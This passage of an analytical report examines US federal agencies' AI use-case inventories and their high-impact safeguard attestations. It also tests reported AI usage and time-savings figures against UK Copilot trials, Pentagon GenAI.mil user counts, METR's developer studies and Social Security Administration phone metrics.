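| 2023 | About 700 | 21 agencies |
| 2024 | About 2,100 | Large, midsize and small agencies |
| 2025 | More than 3,600 | 41 agencies |

*The 2022 total is GAO's. The 2023 and 2024 totals are own calculations from Brookings' percentages.*

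The total fell by about 40% between the first two inventories, even though ChatGPT came out and interest in AI soared in that period. Agencies more likely changed their minds about which research projects and plans to list than abandoned 500 uses of AI.

The 2024 total also depends on the date of the count. In March 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) put it at more than 1,700. The 2025 total is more than double that figure, but 69% above the later 2024 count.

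NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the 2025 increase. It was one of the two agencies with the most uses in fiscal 2022, but listed only 18 in 2024 and then 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman attributed the jump to changes in reporting, mainly the addition of research and development, and said the agency's actual use had not changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government-wide total rose by about 50%.

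The size of the Energy Department's list has also changed with how research is treated. The list grew in 2023, shrank in 2024 and then more than quadrupled to 340 uses in 2025. NASA and Energy together account for almost half of that year's government-wide increase, though Energy may also have started many new projects.

#### From 32 to 282

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose almost ninefold at 11 agencies, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Some of this widely quoted increase was certainly real, because chatbots had become widely available only in late 2022 and agencies were still working out how to use them.

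But most of the 282 generative AI uses were still ideas or in development. Agencies had recorded only a need and a purpose for 84, and were still buying or developing another 75. The remaining 123 included systems under test and some that agencies had retired, so fewer than 44% of the 282 were in regular use.

Changes in reporting both raised and lowered the count. DHS, one of the 11 agencies, was disclosing uses it had previously withheld. Energy and NASA listed less AI in 2024 than in 2023 because new guidance had clarified which research to leave out. GAO looked for duplicate and missing entries and judged the data reliable enough for "a general overview" of what agencies reported, which is a much weaker claim than saying that generative AI use grew ninefold.

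The 2025 rules make it harder to compare the next inventories with those from 2024. In 2024, 61% of the generative AI uses supported agencies' internal work, such as improving written communications. Many uses like these are now among the 20 that an agency can report once for the whole organization. An agency could therefore give a chatbot to every employee and still list fewer generative AI uses than the year before.

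### What agencies attest about high-impact AI

OMB's April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or access to government services. It gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put seven safeguards in place for high-impact AI and requires them to safely stop any use that does not comply.

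| Safeguard | What OMB requires | What the inventory form asks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Whether the agency has tested the AI |
| Impact assessment | A signed document on purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the AI | Whether the assessment and review are complete, and what the potential impacts are |
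| Monitoring | Continued testing and periodic human review | Whether a process exists |
| Training | Regular training for the people who operate the AI | Whether the agency provides it |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Whether there is a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people affected, when appropriate | Whether there is an appeal process |
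| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Which steps the agency has taken |

Of the form's nine questions on these safeguards, seven are multiple-choice, one lets the agency select from a list, and only the one about potential impacts asks for a written explanation. If one agency tested a facial recognition tool on ten photographs and another tested the same tool on 10,000, both could truthfully answer that they tested it, and neither would have to publish the result.

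ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify, as described by EconoTimes, does not show how often the app identifies the wrong person. The app sends facial images, fingerprints and photographs of identity documents to matching systems that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs. Asked about monitoring for harm, ICE answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results or error rate. It also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. ICE may still have met OMB's rules, which let an agency without access to a model test it by observing its outputs, or CBP may have done the testing.

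EconoTimes reported that GAO reviewed DHS's January 2026 inventory that February and found that it contained the required information. In October, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in Just Security that the inventory did not give the public enough detail to assess particular systems. Both can be right, because GAO checked whether DHS had supplied what the rules require, and the rules require very little information about performance.

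A "yes" may also mean less than it did two years ago. OMB's 2024 rules explicitly required agencies to check whether their AI performed worse for some demographic groups, but the 2025 memo does not repeat that requirement. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. VA may still be taking the same care but publishing less about it.

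#### Uses that escape the questions

An agency does not have to apply all seven safeguards to a pilot of limited scale and duration. Its chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish the number of safeguards it has waived.

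The most important way for agencies to avoid the requirements for high-impact AI is to determine that a use is not high-impact, even if it falls in a category that OMB presumes is. They did so for 110 uses in the 2025 inventories, according to FedScoop. Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact, 215 of them at VA. HHS, which also provides health services and has the longest inventory, labeled very few. The two departments do different work, but such a large difference suggests that they also interpret the definition differently.

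Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. Eight other uses gained the label. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

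That reason is sometimes sound. DHS says its ELITE tool only extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and that officers check each lead before acting. If they do, an error in the software should matter less. But Friedler objects that AI usually informs a person, so it is hard to tell when it is the principal basis for a decision. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. Under her test, ELITE would probably need the safeguards, and so would many less consequential tools.

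### After the April 2026 deadline

Brookings reported in April 2026 that agencies had left out some of the required safeguard information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Agencies first published these inventories in January, more than two months before the safeguards were due, so a blank did not necessarily mean an agency was breaking the rules. The agency may not have finished the work, or may have done it without recording it.

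Several agencies revised their inventories around the deadline. Some added detail and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Nobody appears to have published a government-wide count of how many uses complied by April 3, or how many were shut down because they did not.

DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted its update in July. It had filled in most of the safeguard answers, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported, but some uses had changed category instead:

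- CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard answers it had previously published.
- ICE moved a license plate reader from deployed to pilot, which exempts it from the safeguards if the pilot is small and short. The tool had been running since September 2025. ICE deleted its safeguard answers too, all of which had read "in-progress".
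- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards. It also stated that an appeal process was not applicable.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July to the uses with no published safeguards. The inventory alone doesn't show whether DHS had the safeguards and was late to report them or was using high-impact AI that it should have stopped.

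The update also showed errors in the January inventory. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in July it gave the tool's start date as June 2025. GAO had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, but an inventory can pass that kind of check even if an agency has put a working system in the wrong category.

#### Has anyone tested the safeguards?

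The closest thing to an audit of the safeguards is the DHS inspector general's report from early 2025. DHS had "limited evidence" to support its view that its AI use met federal requirements, and no formal process for validating the data in its AI reports, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI, privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The report predates the current rules, and weak records do not prove that DHS skipped the work. But its published answers deserve less trust if it could not document its compliance for its own inspector general.

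Court records make it possible to check one related safeguard, the privacy assessment that should precede a system's launch. Mackler describes a tool that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny, which US Citizenship and Immigration Services expanded nationwide before anyone had approved its assessment. This is one case, from an author who wants stricter oversight, but it shows that an auditor could test an attestation by comparing the date on the assessment with the launch date.

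Dates would not show whether an assessment was any good. ICE's now-retired Hurricane Score estimated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. According to Mackler, the score partly depended on how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. Closer monitoring could therefore raise someone's score, which could justify still closer monitoring. A reader could not learn from a "yes" on testing whether the testers had noticed this. To check, an auditor would need the test plan, the results and a list of the score's inputs.

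Agencies could also have trouble attesting to safeguards if they cannot identify the AI that needs them. SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general considered the fraud pilot high-impact because it could flag loans as fraudulent, but SBA managers disagreed. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses.

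### Reading an entry

FedScoop found the changes at DHS by comparing two versions of the same inventory. Such comparisons are probably the most productive way to use the inventories, because a downgrade or a changed start date gives outsiders something specific to ask about. The comparisons work only if readers can trace each AI use from one version to the next. OMB's form has a field for an identification number, but not every agency maintains these numbers, according to FedScoop, and OMB lets agencies remove them from their public lists. Publishing the numbers would take almost no effort and would keep a use from seeming to disappear when an agency renames it.

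An inventory entry is a good starting point for requesting a system's impact assessment or test results, though readers should first confirm that the system is running. If a use isn't in the inventory, that is weak evidence that the agency doesn't have it, especially in law enforcement or at an agency that has only recently begun to collect entries from all its offices. Readers should treat a safeguard marked "yes" as the agency's promise until someone outside the program has seen the supporting records.

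## Can reported AI usage and time savings be believed?

The AI inventories do not show how many people use a tool or how much time it saves them. Agencies announce those figures separately, in speeches, press releases and evaluation reports. Usage counts usually come from system logs, so they are often right, but they may include people who tried the tool only once. Most figures for time saved come from asking users, who can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

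### What counts as a user

The UK government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organizations a license for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, from October to December 2024. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole trial. One of the 12 organizations published its own evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Together they show how much the share of "users" depends on the definition:

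| Count | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses issued | 1,000 at Business and Trade | The department offered the tool |
| Used in the past 30 days | About 80% across the whole trial | Most people had not dropped it |
| Used in a given week | 64% at Business and Trade | Many people found a regular use for it |
| Used on a given working day | 30% at Business and Trade | Fewer than a third relied on it daily |
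| Actions per license on each working day | 1.14 at Business and Trade | Typical use was light |

Business and Trade could truthfully have claimed 1,000 users, 640 or 300. None of these numbers measures how much work people finished with the tool, which is harder to count and may not rise with activity. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites an analysis by CircleCI, a company whose service tests software as developers write it. Across thousands of teams, testing activity rose 59%, but the median team added 7% fewer changes to the main version of its program.

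#### The Pentagon's 1.5 million

In December 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots. Officials have announced a series of user counts since then:

| Date in 2026 | Number | What officials said they were counting |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million | "Unique users" |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, who had entered more than 57 million prompts |
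| Mid-June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the site |
| September | 1.7 million | Users |

The February count comes from the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the May count from CDAO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), the September count from Fortune (2026), and the late June count from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026).

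The mid-June figure is the outlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave it in a talk covered by DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). If 1.5 million people used the site every day and just over 1.6 million had ever used it, more than nine in ten people who had ever tried it were daily users. By comparison, 30% of license holders at Business and Trade used Copilot on a typical working day.

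The number of prompts doesn't fit daily use either. Fifty-seven million prompts from 1.3 million users is about 44 each in more than five months, or roughly two a week. At one prompt each per working day, 1.5 million people would have reached 57 million in 38 working days. Many users joined late, use may have jumped between May and June, and Michael spoke of "AI" in general, which could include other tools. But the most likely explanation is that Michael took a count of everyone who had ever logged in and described it as daily use. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* then reported "1.5 million daily users".

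A count of everyone who has ever logged in can only go up, even if half of them stop using the tool. The share of the workforce is also uncertain. Michael put the workforce at 3.5 million, while Fortune used 3 million, counting military members and civilians. CDAO says the site's users include contractors. If the 1.7 million includes contractors and the 3 million does not, the calculated share is too high.

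Even so, the September figure is good evidence that more than a million people at the Defense Department have tried a chatbot at work, up from the 80,000 AI users Michael reported for December. It does not show how many of them still use one.

### Where 26 minutes a day came from

Claims about time saved are harder to check than usage counts because they depend on how long the work would have taken without the tool. Some are only examples, such as Michael's claim in the same talk that staff could load papers into a chatbot and draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Michael named no particular report, and the 200 hours is a guess at how long the work would have taken without the chatbot.

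The Government Digital Service's estimate is more careful. Near the end of the UK trial, the service asked license holders how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with answer ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so 10 to 20 minutes would become 15, and counted the top answer as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, which the service converted to 13 working days a year. It had no control group, and it told readers that the savings were self-reported.

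Survey respondents were not typical of license holders, since people who don't use a tool have little reason to fill in a survey about it. The service received 7,115 responses, equal to 36% of the licenses. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, but about 20% of license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, according to the logs.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agency gives a tool to 1,000 people. Three hundred answer a survey and report saving 30 minutes a day on average, and the other 700 in fact save 5 minutes. The true average is:

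(300 × 30 + 700 × 5) / 1,000 = 12.5 minutes

The agency would report 30, and every answer it received could be honest and correct.

The same arithmetic gives a rough range for the UK trial. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average would be about 21 minutes per license. If nobody outside the survey saved any time, it would be about 9 minutes. The true average could be anywhere in that range, assuming the respondents judged their own savings correctly.

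### Diaries and a stopwatch

Business and Trade tested that assumption on a small scale. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licenses to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week in November 2024, it asked license holders to keep a diary of every task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. It received 300 usable diaries, a 32% response rate, and 82% of them came from volunteers.

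The diary also asked whether people had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it, which most surveys don't ask. If the output went unused or the person would not otherwise have done the task, the department counted the time as lost. This is a bit harsh, since a new task can be worth doing, but it avoids counting savings on work that nobody needed.

The adjustment cut the average saving by more than half, from about an hour per task to a little under half an hour. Both averages are weighted by how often each kind of task appeared. Spread over the 300 diaries and five working days, the adjusted saving comes to about 25 minutes a day per person, almost the same as the Government Digital Service's figure of 26. Without the adjustment, it would have been close to an hour a day.

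*Own calculation from the department's rounded averages.*

Both numbers still depend on users' guesses about how long the work would have taken otherwise. To check those guesses, the department had six Copilot users and five non-users do short tasks while an observer timed them. A second analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving in diaries, before and after adjustment | Timed with Copilot | Timed without | Accuracy with and without |
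|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 96 and 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 and 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |
| Slides | 48 and 0 minutes | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Data analysis | 120 and 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

Copilot users summarized reports much faster and better. They saved 13 seconds on an email, though diary keepers had put the saving at about 12 minutes. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although diary keepers had reported one of the largest savings there before adjustment. The diaries understated the time saved on slides. The adjusted saving was zero, but Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, with much worse slides.

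With 11 people, differences in skill could explain any one of these results, and the timed tasks were shorter than many in the diaries. The department treated the results only as a supplement to its other evidence. They do suggest that users estimate time savings more accurately on some tasks than on others, so applying the same discount to every task would not correct a survey.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Staff without licenses had not noticed colleagues getting more done. Some users said they spent the time on more valuable work. Others said they spent it on training or a lunchtime walk, and an agency can't count time spent walking as a budget saving, though it may benefit staff.

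#### Adding a comparison group

A third British evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared how long users and non-users spent on eight routine tasks. It surveyed 1,716 of the department's 3,549 license holders and 2,535 staff without a license, and adjusted for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. Its main estimate is that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

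The 19 minutes and the 26 minutes probably measure different things, although the first looks like a cautious version of the second. The department also reports savings of 26 minutes a day on searching for information and 25 on writing email. Both are above 19, so the 19 seems to be an average across the eight tasks, not their total. If so, the total would be 152 minutes, or about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour.

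The comparison group improved on the earlier designs, but all the times in the study were still self-reported. The department had no figures from before the trial, and it gave out licenses first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues. The people who got them may have been keener and better organized, and so quicker at their email anyway.

### When belief and measurement disagree

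The best-known test of whether people can judge their own time savings comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

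In one study, programmers expected AI to cut the time their work took by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut that time by 20%, but the work had taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

The 119 minutes also came from the programmers who held the mistaken belief. They recorded the time they spent on each task, and usually their screens as well. They could say how long a task had taken but not how long it would have taken otherwise, which could be estimated only because a coin flip had decided the conditions for each task. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saved them rely on the same kind of judgment that these programmers got wrong.

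The slowdown is out of date because the programmers used tools from the first half of 2025. They also worked on large projects they already knew very well. Becker and colleagues cite earlier trials in which programmers finished tasks 21% and 56% faster with AI, though researchers had set those tasks. The result that still matters for agencies is the 39-point gap between the time programmers believed AI saved them and its measured effect.

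METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that programmers who had taken part in the first study were now 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster. Both margins of error include no effect. For the returning group, the range runs from 38% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said that AI could finish some of those tasks in two hours instead of 20. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI probably helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger than it measured. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off.

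In the UK survey, people who ignored the tool mostly did not respond, which made the average time saving too high. In METR's second trial, enthusiasts took part less, which made the average too low. Whether a time-saving figure is likely to be too high or too low depends on who had a reason not to take part.

#### Faster at what?

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. People do more of what AI makes easy, including things they would not otherwise have done. Business and Trade's adjustment tried to correct for this.

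These answers may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

### Social Security's telephone figures

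The Social Security Administration takes the figures it publishes for its national 800 number from its phone system, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of how long calls took. After Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned the figures, the agency's inspector general audited them. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) found them accurate. They still gave callers a very poor idea of how long they would wait.

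The agency's main measure is the "average speed of answer", which was 15.9 minutes in fiscal 2025. A caller who faces a wait of more than five minutes can ask for a callback. If they accept right away, the agency counts their wait as zero, however long the callback takes.

Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives the real waits: 59 minutes on average for people who stayed on the line, and an hour and 51 minutes for people who took a callback. The audit counted 9.3 million calls in the first group and 23.8 million in the second. Those numbers nearly reproduce the official figure:

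(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 = 16.6 minutes

With the real callback time in place of the zero, the average is 96 minutes, six times the published one:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) / 33.1 = 96 minutes

Waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so it is reasonable to report the two separately. But there is no good reason to count callback waits as zero in an average wait time. The Social Security Administration (2025) did this when it said, in its statement on the audit, that it had cut "the average wait time" from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September.

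The definition probably also explains a contradiction that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) had found in June. The agency's website gave an average of 19.2 minutes, but the same page showed it had answered fewer than 10% of calls within 20 minutes. Both figures can be true if millions of callbacks count as zero minutes in the average but not as quick answers in the percentage.

The wait figures also leave out about 25 million calls that ended without service, roughly a quarter of all calls in a year when the agency served 68 million callers. Some callers hung up, some missed their callback, and some heard a message telling them to try later. The agency also cancels any callback it has not made by the end of the day.

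#### Calls that the chatbot handled

Social Security's phone system includes an AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automated services handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. Nextgov reported that automation handled 37% of calls that year, slightly more than employees did.

The agency at first counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, so a person who asked three questions could count three times. It corrected the method in April 2025, and the inspector general specifically vouched for this count only from May to September. The audit did not test the fiscal 2024 figures, which came from a different phone system. The tenfold rise therefore compares a partly corrected number with an unaudited one, though counting errors alone are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

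"Handled" also doesn't mean that the caller got the right answer. People who speak with an employee can take a survey after the call, and 87% of those who answered it said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. People who deal only with the automated system are not offered that survey. Nextgov reported that nearly 4 million callers hung up on the system from May to September before getting help. The agency says it reviews transcripts of automated calls. If it published the results from a random sample, they could show how often the chatbot is right.

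The inspector general recalculated the figures from the phone system's data, which is a sound test of the arithmetic. The audit also disclosed what the definition leaves out, but the agency still responded by announcing that its figures were accurate.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

If the question is whether a tool saves time, the four common kinds of evidence rank as follows, from strongest to weakest:

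| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | That the tool caused a change, for these people and tasks | Slow and expensive, and people may refuse to go without the tool |
| Before-and-after comparison | That a result changed | Other things changed too |
| Survey | What users think of the tool | Users guess, and non-users rarely answer |
| Usage log | Who used the tool and how often | Shows nothing about benefit |

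Usage logs are the best evidence of how many people use a tool, and surveys are a poor substitute. Logs can also help check claims about time savings. Business and Trade averaged 1.14 actions per license per working day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the average license to save 26 minutes a day. Using the tool to summarize a long report could save that much time, but the timed evidence indicates that using it for an email could not.

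Social Security's phone lines show why a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July. The agency had a newer phone system and more automation than the year before, but in July it also began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to answer the phones. The two averages don't show how much of the improvement came from AI. The inspector general did not examine what happened to service at the field offices those employees had left.

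Better data don't settle how much time AI saves. The research group Epoch AI studied the work records of 41 contributors to one software project. The share of working days on which a contributor produced at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this falls short of causal evidence because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI.

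An agency with too few licenses for everyone who wants one can run a randomized trial at little extra cost by drawing names at random and comparing the people who got a license with those who did not. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 licenses to randomly chosen staff, but then picked its comparison group from colleagues whom license holders had named. An agency can no longer run such a trial once everyone has the tool, as at the Defense Department, or once people refuse to work without it, as METR found.

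#### What surveys are good for

Surveys are still worth doing because they are cheap and quick, can reach thousands of people in every kind of job, and collect information that logs don't. METR has documented survey errors more thoroughly than most, but it still recommends that AI companies run surveys.

Self-reports are most useful for showing where users find a tool disappointing. Business and Trade's diary keepers were satisfied with Copilot for 80% of the tasks they recorded, but for only 54% of presentations and 57% of scheduling tasks. In the cross-government trial, policy staff said the tool struggled with nuance and conflicting opinions, and some users limited their use because they worried about sensitive data. A manager can act on answers like these without knowing whether the average saving is 26 minutes or 9. Comparisons within one survey are also more reliable than its totals,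 because people who exaggerate probably do so for most tasks.

People's choices about a tool can back up what they say about it. In the UK trial, 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Microsoft, which sells the product, says that nine of the 12 organizations chose to keep their licenses. That is decent evidence that managers thought it useful, but it doesn't show how much time Copilot saved.

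An agency can make its surveys more reliable by matching answers to usage logs, which would show how many nonrespondents never opened the tool. It can also phone a random sample of nonrespondents, and ask users whether they used the output and whether the task needed doing. METR suggests asking managers as well as users, since managers may judge the value of the work more realistically. The agency should also publish the response rate beside the minutes saved, because 26 minutes reported by a third of license holders is a different claim from 26 minutes reported by all of them.
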